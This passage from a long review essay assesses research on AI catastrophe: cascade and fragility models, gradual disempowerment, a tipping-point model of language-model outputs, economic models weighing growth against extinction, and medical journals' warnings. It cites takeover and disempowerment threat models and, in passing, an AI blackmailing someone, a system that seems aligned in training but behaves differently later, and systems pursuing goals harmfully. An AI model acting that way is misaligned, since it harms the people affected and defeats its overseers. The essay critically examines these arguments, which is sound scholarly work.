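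If Schwartz is right, physicists will soon be trying to supervise work they can't follow, a situation that people worried about AI have been describing for years. But those interviewed were mostly troubled by having too many papers to read and by not knowing how students would develop intuition if they never did long calculations. Raju had stopped taking PhD students until he could see what they would face. Sarah Demers of Yale, who was leading work on an AI policy statement for the American Physical Society, described "existential conversations" in Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026), but these were about what physics is for, not about extinction. The astrophysicist Adam Frank was alarmed, but in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026) he rejected the industry's reasons for alarm and worried about how people would keep their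 humanity.

All this is good evidence for the first premise of the argument about AI, that machines may come to exceed human ability. Physicists are well placed to judge that, at least in physics. But it is almost no evidence about what such machines would want, and a theorist who has watched Astra correct his calculations knows no more about that than anyone else.

The interviewees also considered whether they would give up physics done by humans for a theory of quantum gravity. Schwartz said he would. Harlow said he probably wouldn't even look at the answer, and would find a bar where he could play the piano.

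## What did complex-systems researchers change?

Tegmark and Roberts both asked what a single, extremely powerful machine could do. Researchers who study complex systems are more interested in the ways many smaller failures could combine. The parts of a complex system affect one another so much that studying them separately doesn't show how the whole will behave. Economies and ecosystems are complex in this sense, but a jet engine is only complicated, because each part does a known job.

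The complex-systems approach produced arguments for catastrophe that don't depend on superintelligence or, in some cases, on a misaligned machine. Several objections to the older argument don't apply to the new ones, but it is harder to say what would prove them wrong.

### Feedback, cascades and tipping points

Feedback occurs when a change in a system affects how the system changes next. Reinforcing feedback makes the change bigger. If customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, which brings the bank closer to failing and frightens more customers. Balancing feedback makes the change smaller, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. A tipping point is a threshold past which reinforcing feedback dominates, so that a small push produces a large change that is hard to reverse.

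A cascade is a chain of failures in which each one can set off others. Suppose each failure triggers m others on average. The first failure causes m more, those cause m², and so on, so the expected total is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

If m is 0.5, a cascade has 2 failures on average. If m is 0.99, it has 100. If m is 1 or more, the average has no limit, and the cascade may continue until every component has failed.

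When m, the average number of further failures that each failure triggers, is close to 1, small changes in it greatly change the expected size of a cascade. Cutting m from 0.99 to 0.98 halves the expected size from 100 failures to 50. The average is also a poor guide to what usually happens. If the number of failures that each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, about half of all cascades at m = 0.99 stop after one or two failures, and a few very large ones raise the average to 100. People could depend on such a system for a long time and see only minor breakdowns.

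### The fragile world

In 2019 Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls so far have been white (good for humanity) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (*Futures*, 2020), David Manheim argued that enough white and grey balls could also be fatal, because civilisation comes to depend on all of them at once.

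His simplest model is a system that needs every one of its N components. If they fail independently, with probabilities F1 to FN, the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F1) × (1 − F2) × … × (1 − FN)

If ten components each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is nearly 10 per cent. With a hundred components, it is 63 per cent. A family farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and if it lost one of these, it could borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellites, specialised chips and remote servers, and its neighbours depend on the same ones, so they may be unable to help if one fails.

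Manheim's best evidence is that firms often don't know what they depend on. Carmakers had tried to reduce the risks in their supply chains, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down. He also argues that firms will spend too little on protection, because a firm can lose no more than its own existence and so has no incentive to pay to prevent the further damage its failure would do to everyone else. Moderate spending on safety may even make things worse. If failures become rare, people come to depend more on a weak system before it breaks, and by then they may have lost the older equipment and skills they would need to return to earlier methods.

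Manheim concludes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. This claim is much stronger than his evidence supports. The car industry survived the loss of its pigment factory, and the formula leaves out backups. If each of the hundred components had an equally reliable, independent backup, the chance of failure would drop from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. Manheim accepts that engineers have made computer networks resilient in this way, but replies that they prepare for the faults they expect.

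Unusually for this literature, he lists assumptions that must all be true for the hypothesis to hold. New technology must keep favouring efficiency over robustness in at least one critical system, such as food or transport. Growth must not make resources so abundant that robustness becomes easy to provide. Some weaknesses must also remain hard to find. The paper mentions AI only in passing, but AI could undermine the last assumption by finding hidden weaknesses, or support it by running systems that nobody understands.

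In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) combine this idea with other research on systemic risk. They argue that lists of catastrophic risks usually include only hazards, such as asteroids, pandemics and AI. The harm a hazard does also depends on how vulnerable the world is and how much its connections amplify the damage. For example, in March 2021 a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in trade. They add latent risk, which has no effect until circumstances change. For example, humanity has used up most of the easily reached fossil fuels, which might make it impossible to industrialise again after a collapse.

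Complex-systems researchers point to growing connections, shrinking diversity and greater dependence on technology as signs that vulnerability is rising. Air passenger numbers rose from 2 to 4 billion a year between 2000 and 2019, and a few species of grain supply much of the world's food. Connections also help, because a region with a bad harvest can buy food from elsewhere. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow the image of a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each less likely to fall, but any ladder that does fall pulls down the rest.

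The researchers' argument would be weaker if large shocks did less damage as the world became more connected. COVID-19 is evidence for both sides, since air travel spread the virus while international science and trade helped to spread the vaccines. Their framework is mainly a checklist, and they acknowledge that it isn't a complete causal model. They write little about AI and cite other people's work on how it might lead to catastrophe. They are also insiders in the field. Most of them worked at CSER in Cambridge, Sandberg was a co-author, and three had also worked on the publication count by Jehn and colleagues.

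### Catastrophe without a takeover

Two of the works they cite apply this kind of reasoning to AI in detail. One, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms from many AI systems wear down society's ability to recover until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

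She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have ruined public debate, and criminals can break into networks through people's refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments can't cooperate because trust has gone, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

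Several parts of Kasirzadeh's scenario have a basis in real events. She cites researchers who explored whether drug-discovery software could design poisons similar to the nerve agent VX, and the use of spyware against government critics in Greece and Poland. She has no comparable evidence that the harms would combine as she describes. She answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the world is now much more connected, as COVID-19 showed. But COVID-19 also showed that the world can absorb a global shock.

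The scenario also depends on a trigger that would be a disaster in any society. A smaller trigger would better illustrate the theory that accumulated harms can leave a society unable to survive a shock that a healthy one would withstand. The theory suggests measuring recovery times, because many systems take longer to recover from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. If power grids, markets and public trust kept recovering as quickly as before while AI spread, that would count against the theory.

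*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a less dramatic process that doesn't require a collapse. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Voting, strikes and consumer choice give people some deliberate control, but people have more influence because they are needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police. This influence works even when nobody is trying to exert it.

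If AI does this work better and more cheaply, firms and governments that keep humans in charge will lose out to those that don't. People's wages then shrink, along with their power as consumers, and states come to rely on taxes from AI companies. Attempts to fix one part can weaken another. For instance, if a government taxed AI companies to give everyone an income, its citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. In the mild version, people stay rich but lose control of their future. In the severe version, they can't afford land, energy or food because machines can use the same resources more profitably.

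Thorstad's objections to power-seeking arguments don't apply here, because this argument doesn't require AI systems to seek power. Every system could do exactly what its owner asked. The argument does assume AI that can replace people in almost every role, and it relies heavily on competition.

Kulveit and colleagues' strongest evidence is the record of rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxes on their citizens, and are often less accountable to them. They also note that labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for more than a century. This shows how much the economy still depends on people, but also that a century of automation didn't reduce that dependence. They answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to move to others, whereas AI could do the new tasks too.

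That answer seems right if AI becomes as capable as they expect. The step from losing economic importance to losing all influence is weaker. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it kept them. Pensioners do little paid work but have plenty of political power. Kulveit and colleagues could correctly reply that both cases occur in societies that still need human workers, but that means no existing society provides a proper test of their central claim.

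They give no probability of their own, but one co-author writes in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), an essay published by Imagining the Digital Future, that the chance of disempowerment and extinction, whether sudden or gradual, may be more than half.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes matters worse. The societies they describe slide towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often organised against technologies they disliked. He thinks the biggest upheaval could come before powerful AI exists, from people's reactions to its expected arrival.

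He overstates this a little. The citizens in Kasirzadeh's account do resist surveillance, but their governments respond with more of it, and Kulveit and colleagues explain at length why resistance might backfire. Still, resistance hardly ever works in either account. Frightened people can lower the cascade's m as the damage mounts, by switching systems off, passing laws or going on strike. An argument for catastrophe has to show that they would do too little or act too late. Jedlička's point isn't entirely reassuring, though, because a violent conflict over AI could also be a catastrophe.

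### A tipping point inside a language model

The physicist Neil Johnson, who once led a complexity research group at Oxford, looked for a tipping point within the AI itself. In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), he and Huo tried to calculate the point at which a language model's answer will turn from good to bad.

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It represents each word as a vector, or arrow. An attention head, one of the model's basic components, takes a weighted average of the arrows for the words so far. In Johnson and Huo's simplified model, the next word is the one whose arrow has the largest dot product with that average. The dot product of two arrows is a number that gets larger when they are longer or point in more similar directions.

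They sort words into good (correct or harmless) and bad. A harmless prompt gives good words a lead. But if a good word matches bad words better than it matches itself, every good word the model writes reduces that lead. The number of good words before the switch is

n* = (lead from the prompt ÷ lead lost with each new good word) − good words already in the prompt

If the prompt contains no good words, a lead of 0.4 that shrinks by 0.1 with each good word the model produces is gone after four words. The model then produces bad words indefinitely. A word can match another word better than it matches itself if the other word's arrow is longer. If all the arrows had the same length, there would be no tipping point of this kind.

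The formula is exact for a single attention head. Johnson and Huo reported one numerical example, in which the formula and a full simulation of the head both gave a switch after ten steps. This confirms their algebra but doesn't show that real chatbots work this way, and they tested no commercial model. A follow-up, *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (2025), argued that a model's many layers can amplify the effect. In *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (2026), Johnson and Huo measured the competing gaps and found that they grew by a factor of up to 617 between the first layer and the next-to-last. They compared their simplified theory to a paper plane, which can't capture everything about modern aviation.

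Tests on trained models came in 2026, when Johnson and Huo used six small ones for *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*. The models had 124 to 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The formula correctly predicted whether bad output would come immediately or later in 16 of 18 cases. Always guessing "immediately" would have been right in 13, so the formula's advantage was only three cases. A method with a 13-in-18 chance of being right each time would get at least 16 right about 9 per cent of the time.

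In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026), Johnson and Huo added a model with 12 billion parameters and reported 19 correct forecasts out of 21. The questions included whether the Earth is flat and whether vaccines are dangerous. This time they compared the result with tossing a coin, which is too easy a standard when most answers go bad immediately. They also studied 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who had come to harm, and found that bad content earlier in a conversation strongly predicted more of it. That fits their theory, but it could also happen if chatbots simply copy the tone of a conversation. Testing the formula directly requires access to the arrows inside the model, which outsiders can't see in most commercial chatbots.

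None of this work predicts a catastrophe. Telling someone that the Earth is flat doesn't involve a plan to seize power, and the formula has no term for a goal. The work is indirectly connected to Manheim's pigment factory, because millions of people use copies of the same model and a fault in it would affect all of them. The amount of harm would depend on what people had let the model control. PSW Science's *The 2,523rd Meeting of the Society*, a notice for a lecture by Johnson, promised "the engineering tools to finally build AI we can trust", which is far more than 21 cases can support.

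### Melanie Mitchell's objections

Complexity research has also produced one of the best-known critics of the argument for catastrophe. Melanie Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. *Existential risk from AI*, an episode of the Towards Data Science podcast, introduced her as a prominent sceptic. Mind Matters' *Santa Fe Prof Dissects End-of-World Super-AI Claims* (2022) reported on an essay she wrote that year, in which she criticised Bostrom's story of a machine that destroys humanity because someone told it to make paper clips. She argued that in every intelligent creature we know of, goals and values develop together with intelligence and a social life, so it makes little sense to imagine a machine with superhuman understanding and a crude goal that somebody typed in.

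This is a good objection to the paperclip story as a forecast. Bostrom's thesis is only that such a machine is possible, and developers now train models on vast amounts of human writing, which is closer to what Mitchell would expect. But a system can also pick up the wrong goal in training, as did the agent that kept walking to where the coin used to be.

Mitchell has also objected to the evidence. According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, she said that Friedman's claims about superintelligence lacked scientific support, and that training data could explain stories of AI teaching itself languages or pursuing hidden agendas. She is right that such stories often leave out the ordinary explanation, but that explanation doesn't make the behaviour safe, since a model that blackmails someone because its training data contained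 stories about blackmail still harms that person.

Mitchell's examples of machine weakness have aged less well. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, she and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discussed how ChatGPT failed to draw a room without an elephant and then told her there was no elephant in the picture. Narayanan explained that the chatbot couldn't see what a separate image generator had drawn. That flaw in an old product doesn't show the limits of current systems, which now correct physicists' calculations.

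It is unclear whether Mitchell has changed her mind about catastrophe. The Yale Review's page *Melanie Mitchell* lists a June 2026 essay called "Jagged Intelligence", subtitled "The dangerous unknowns at the heart of LLMs" (large language models). This warning isn't evidence that she has changed her mind, because a system can be dangerous simply by failing when people rely on it.

Mitchell's criticism of the runaway machine also barely weakens the systemic accounts. In 2022 she complained that people worried about superintelligence and people worried about everyday harms hardly talked to each other. Kasirzadeh makes a similar complaint, and in her theory she tries to connect the two concerns by asking whether everyday harms could add up to an existential one.

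### Can anyone test the systemic accounts?

These accounts are more realistic than the paperclip story in that they include companies, governments and people with conflicting interests. Many of their parts are also easier to test. For example, researchers can count how many firms share a supplier. One study Manheim cites found that 12 to 13 per cent of firms' direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further up the chain. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws become.

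But they don't say what results would show they were wrong. Poverty would support the severe version of their account, and prosperity would fit the mild one, in which economic growth hides people's loss of control. A better test would be a country where labour's share of income fell sharply. If its citizens kept real power over their government for decades afterwards, that would count heavily against the central claim.

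*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns one version of gradual disempowerment into a flowchart. More capable AI leads to wider use, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford to live. The flowchart makes it easier to see where the process might stop, for example if redistribution kept people who lost their jobs from going hungry. It has no probabilities or dates, so it doesn't show how likely the final outcome is. The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave both in a forecast that Kulveit and colleagues quote. He put a 40 per cent chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AI between 2030 and 2040, in a way that leads to extinction, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. Events can count against that forecast, although he didn't derive the numbers from a model.

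Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her theory is too complex to predict anything, and replies that the complexity is an advantage because it gives people more things to monitor. But monitoring helps only if someone knows which readings are dangerous, and she leaves the critical thresholds to later research. She does recommend building simulations and checking them against historical data, which would be a real test of the theory.

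Even a good simulation might not predict how large a disaster would be. An error of 0.01 in m can change the expected cascade from 100 failures to an unlimited number, and nobody can measure m that precisely for the whole world. Testing whether AI raises m in a particular industry is much easier. Researchers could compare hospitals or banks that all rely on one AI model with others that use several, and see whose failures spread further.

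## How did economics and medicine take up the arguments?

Economists can ask what chance of AI killing everyone would be worth taking without knowing how it might happen. Charles Jones, who studies economic growth at Stanford, presented a simple model of that choice at Princeton's online seminar, the Markus Academy, on 26 May 2023. On 9 May, a group of doctors and public health researchers had responded to the same warnings about superintelligence with an article in a medical journal calling for a moratorium.

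### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, Jones supposes that using advanced AI for T years multiplies everyone's consumption by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate. In his model, humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, so T measures how intensively people use AI. The best T maximizes expected utility, the chance of survival multiplied by the survivors' wellbeing.

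It pays to use the AI a little more until the lives at risk are worth as much as the extra growth. That happens when

v(c) = g / δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American estimates put the value of a 40-year-old's life at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so Jones sets v at 6 for the average American today.

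How fast v rises as people get richer depends on the utility function. Jones uses a standard one:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c if γ is 1

Being dead counts as zero utility, and the constant ū makes the utility of living positive. The parameter γ determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and utility never exceeds ū.

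Jones sets the growth rate, g, at 10 per cent a year, five times the usual American rate, and the annual risk of extinction, δ, at 1 per cent. He calls his risk figures "completely made up". The ratio g/δ is 10, so people should use the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six today. If γ is 1 and today's consumption is set to 1, the value of a year of life is v = 6 + log c, where c is consumption. For v to reach 10, log c has to reach 4, which is a 55-fold rise in consumption. At 10 per cent a year that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent.

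If γ is 2, then v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 per cent. That takes four and a half years, with a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If γ is 3, the best choice is 2.4 years, with a 2 per cent risk. Doubling δ to 2 per cent lowers the ratio to 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so the best choice is not to start for any of the three values of γ.

The one-in-three gamble is less attractive than the 55-fold increase suggests. Expected utility rises from 6 without AI to 6.7 with it, so the planner risks everyone's life for a gain of about 12 per cent. The gain disappears once δ exceeds 1.67 per cent, and nobody can estimate δ that precisely.

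People would also disagree about the gamble because their incomes differ. With γ at 2, a year of life for someone who lives on half the American average is worth only 2.5 years of that person's consumption, so even a yearly risk of 2 per cent would be worth taking for some growth. The average American should refuse the same offer. Jones notes that poorer people would be more willing to gamble, but they can't gamble separately, since extinction would also kill the people who refused.

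### Why medicine changes the answer

In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-off risk. He calculates the highest risk worth taking, which means he doesn't have to guess the actual risk.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
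| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

In the second column, infinite wealth justifies surprisingly little when γ is 2, because utility is 6 today and can't exceed 7. Wealth can therefore add at most one seventh of the maximum. Ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would deliver half of that anyway, after discounting, which leaves one fourteenth, or 7.1 per cent.

This ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives because, as Jones puts it, lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". If AI cut the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, life expectancy would double from 100 to 200 years, and the acceptable extinction risk would rise to nearly 30 per cent.

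This is the best argument in the paper for going ahead, but it compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. Jones acknowledges that it might be better to wait until safety research has reduced the risk. By a rough calculation in his units, if AI would halve the death rate, each year of delay would mean extra deaths equal to about 0.5 per cent of the people now alive. Counting only mortality, a pause is therefore worthwhile if each year of it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about half a percentage point.

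In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a post for effective altruists, Tom Houlden added ordinary growth and the option of pausing to Jones's analysis. Both additions weaken the case for accepting a high risk. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his table of ideal pauses. In the corrected results, a pause is worthwhile in cases that the original code missed.

Jones also found that caring more about future generations can either raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the future counts for more. If AI halves the death rate, it rises above 90 per cent. That second figure depends heavily on the assumption that birth rates stay the same, which means longer lives make the population grow faster for ever. In an example with a fixed number of births, the limit is 50 per cent. Neither figure contradicts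 Bostrom's argument for putting safety ahead of speed, because that argument was about delay, which isn't an option for Jones's planner.

### How much is safety worth?

Jones at first thought the question of how much to spend on reducing the risk from AI was "too open-ended" for standard economics, according to the newspaper DT Next. His paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million value that American policymakers put on a life. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over 20 years, that comes to about 5 per cent of GDP a year. By comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

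Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified in most of the cases he tried, even if future generations are given no weight. His argument doesn't depend entirely on misalignment, because one of the two dangers in his August 2025 slides is people misusing AI, for instance to design a deadly virus whose symptoms take three weeks to appear.

The short calculation has two weak points. First, the $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. If the money removed only a tenth of it, the justified spending would fall to half a per cent of GDP, and nobody knows how much a dollar of research reduces the risk. Second, economists derive the value of a life largely from choices about small risks, such as the extra pay people want for a dangerous job. For a 10 per cent risk, the same multiplication implies that every American should pay $1 million, which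 is more than most of them have.

Still, the conclusion that governments should spend much more doesn't depend on exact numbers. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reach it for catastrophes in general. They advise longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, to rely on the cost-benefit argument in politics, because the longtermist argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now and democratic governments can't act on it.

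### Where does the probability come from?

The best published objection to putting a probability into such a model comes from medical ethics. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that forecasts of AI catastrophe can't draw on empirical evidence, though they weren't writing about Jones. They quote Yudkowsky's chapter in the 2008 anthology, where he pointed out that there were no actuarial statistics for AI, as there are for asteroids, and no precise, confirmed model like the one physicists used to rule out accelerator disasters.

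The Yudkowsky quotation supports Jecker and colleagues less than they suppose, because he was explaining why nobody is entitled to assign AI a *small* probability of catastrophe. A lack of evidence counts against confident low estimates as much as against confident high ones. But Jecker and colleagues are right that this lack of evidence makes any single probability estimate a poor input.

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei put the chance of doom between 10 and 25 per cent, Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99 per cent, and Yann LeCun thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. If γ is 2, all of them except LeCun should want to stop if AI brings no medical benefit, and all except Yampolskiy should want to go ahead if it halves the death rate. The median in the AI Impacts survey, 5 per cent, is just above the 4.9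 per cent cutoff for fast growth.

So the assumption about medicine matters more than whether Hinton or Musk has the better estimate. Using these estimates is also a problem because, as Axios notes, some people count the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control as doom. In Jones's model, doom means that everyone dies, so a person who gives a 20 per cent chance of doom in the wider sense might give a much lower one for δ.

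### A public health warning

In medicine, *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), published in *BMJ Global Health* on 9 May, does not weigh the probability of catastrophe. Two of the five doctors who wrote it, Ruth Mitchell and Carlos Umaña, held senior posts in International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize for its warnings about the health effects of nuclear weapons, so they already had a model for how doctors should respond to a technology that might end civilisation.

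The doctors and public health experts begin with three nearer threats, summarised in BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*. The first is control and manipulation. Their examples include the Kenyan elections of 2013 and 2017, the American election of 2016 and the French election of 2017. They also cite China's Social Credit System and the spread of AI surveillance in at least 75 other countries. The second threat is weapons that choose and attack people without supervision. Small drones could carry these weapons, and an attacker could use them to kill "at an industrial scale". The third is unemployment, with estimates of job losses over the next decade ranging from tens to hundreds of millions.

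The evidence is uneven. A campaign's use of targeted messages doesn't show that the messages changed anyone's vote, and the passage on weapons is mostly about what people could build. The unemployment estimates differ by a factor of about ten. But the link between losing a job and falling ill is well established, and it's the part doctors are best placed to judge. The doctors also warned that biased training data could mean worse care for people with darker skin, as The Star reported in *Health experts ‘must raise alarm on AI threats’* (2023).

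Federspiel and colleagues devote a separate section to self-improving artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could learn the full range of human tasks and improve itself. No past events could serve as evidence, so they reason from what such a machine might do. They argue that a machine much more intelligent and powerful than people could harm or subjugate them, deliberately or not, especially once it is connected to vehicles, weapons and the internet. They add that its arrival could be the "biggest event in human history", a phrase Hawking and his co-authors used in 2014.

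Like the Hawking article, this establishes a possibility but gives no reason to expect an AI to have bad goals. A doctor new to the subject would have to accept without argument that it would.

Their policy demand is narrower than the publicity suggested. In their abstract, they call for regulation, a ban on certain types and uses of AI, and a moratorium on developing self-improving AGI. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which possible serious harm justifies action without waiting for proof. BMJ Group announced a call for a moratorium on "AI research" in general, which would also have stopped work on AI that reads X-rays. David McCoy, one of the five, came close to supporting the broader version. Advisory Board's *Is AI an 'existential threat to humanity'?* (2023) quotes him as saying it was "far from clear" that AI's benefits in medicine outweighed its harms, and that a moratorium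 should last until the law had caught up.

### Replies and later articles

An outside clinician quoted by Advisory Board, a professor of medicine at NYU Langone Health, worried instead that fights over insurance coverage would become fiercer and that algorithms would replace personalised medicine. He did not address the danger of AGI.

Jecker and colleagues give a fuller answer to this kind of warning in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. They argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already doing, that technology executives have a conflict of interest when they lead the debate, and that longtermism can justify neglecting today's poor. They want people to consider existential risk alongside other dangers, such as drug-resistant infections, rather than dismiss it.

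The conflict of interest is real for executives, but it doesn't apply to a group of doctors who want research to stop. Those doctors also address present harms, which make up three of their four threats. Jecker and colleagues also say that if AI wiped out humanity, the people who never came to exist as a result would not be wronged. That may be so, but it leaves out the eight billion people who would die. Jones's spending paper is a good reply to the whole line of criticism, since it counts only those people and still recommends a great deal of spending.

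Surveys from AI Impacts and RAI UK show that AI researchers are divided, but *BMJ Global Health* gave its readers little sign of this in 2023.

Medical journals returned to the subject in 2025. Richard Armitage, a general practitioner in Nottingham, first warned fellow doctors in *Artificial general intelligence* (2025), an article on the website BJGP Life, and then expanded the argument in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (2025). He divides the danger into misuse and misalignment. As examples of misalignment, he suggests that a machine told to improve maternal health might sterilise women by force, and that one told to control infections might quarantine everybody. He wants doctors to form a coalition like the one against nuclear war.

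Armitage's examples are medical versions of the paperclip story, and Mitchell's objection to the original applies to them too, since a system trained on human writing would probably know that nobody meant its goal to be carried out that way. He also mentions the more serious possibility that a system might appear aligned in training and behave differently later. He uses survey evidence too hastily. He cites AI researchers as giving a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2047 and a 50 per cent chance of machines doing all human work by 2116, without remarking on the gap of nearly seventy years. A machine that can match people at everything could presumably do their jobs, so the gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded.

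In August 2025 the *AMA Journal of Ethics* devoted an issue to human extinction and health care. In the opening editorial, *Existential Health Care Ethics*, Kellis (2025) asks whether clinicians have a special duty to help humanity survive, and calls the threats real and neglected. But Kellis distrusts the field that made the subject prominent. The editorial traces a line from eugenics through Julian Huxley's evolutionary humanism to transhumanism and Bostrom, whose definition of existential risk covers threats to enhanced successors as well as to today's humans. Kellis accuses some longtermists of working on projects that worsen inequality and revive eugenics.

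This history gives doctors good reason to examine the future that longtermists want. It has no bearing on whether a misaligned AI would be dangerous, a question the editorial leaves open.

Other journals mostly repeated the warning. Torres, co-author of the critical history of existential risk research, began a 2025 article in a bioethics journal with Toby Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century and Yudkowsky's estimate of more than 95 per cent. A family medicine journal published Huntington's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. In January 2026 the *BMJ* published an article by Ilona Kickbusch on how AI affects human and planetary health. The extracts in HIFA's *BMJ: AI, planetary health and the role of WHO* (2026) present AI as a problem for global governance, alongside climate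 change, pandemics and inequality.

### What did each field check?

Jones tested how the answer changes with people's wealth, their attitude to risk, the speed of growth and the death rate. Economists know how to study these questions, and anyone can redo his calculations. He cites Bostrom, Rees, Yudkowsky and Ord, among others, on the danger itself but doesn't examine their arguments. His model would work equally well for a particle accelerator that made people rich but risked catastrophe. An economist who cites the paper as evidence that AI is dangerous has therefore misread it.

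Medical researchers knew how unemployment, war and failing health systems affect people, and Federspiel and colleagues used some of that knowledge. Medical writers have mainly repeated other people's claims about AGI. In *Global health in the age of AI*, Faerron Guzmán (2024) takes the existential risks as given and asks what the global health community should do about them. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) declares AI an existential threat in one sentence, and *Research on artificial intelligence, machine and deep learning in medicine* (2025) opens with the 2023 statement on extinction before reviewing the medical literature on AI. Jehn and colleagues found that many fields mention existential risk only in passing, as these two papers do.

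Estimates came to look more certain as they spread to other disciplines. In *The Precipice*, Ord guessed that humanity had about a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes over the next century. *Artificial intelligence challenges in the face of biological threats* (2024) gives this as an "imminent probability of occurrence at 16.67%", which makes a rough guess look like a measurement and omits the hundred-year period.

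Jones's result depends most on whether AI could halve the death rate, and he assumed that it might. Armitage lists what AI can already do for patients, such as spotting breast cancer and predicting heart disease, but doesn't estimate how many deaths it could prevent. Epidemiologists could make that estimate, though with wide error bars, and are better qualified to do so than an economist.

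## How did peer review handle these papers?

An editor accepted every journal article described so far, and one or two referees presumably approved most of them. Journals usually keep referees' reports secret, though a few publish them. Otherwise, outsiders have to rely on what the journal publishes with or about a paper, such as the dates it received and accepted the manuscript, the label it gave the article, the acknowledgments, and any later correction or reply.

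Very few rejections in this literature are public. One exception is Caves's comment on Gott's rule, which *Nature* turned down in 2000. The surviving evidence shows how particular papers got into print, but it is hard to tell from it whether referees spent twenty years rejecting bad papers on AI catastrophe or let nearly everything through. Authors can also resubmit a rejected paper to other journals. If each of five journals independently has a one in five chance of accepting a paper, the chance that at least one accepts it is 67 per cent, and readers see only the acceptance.

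### From a meeting to a physics journal

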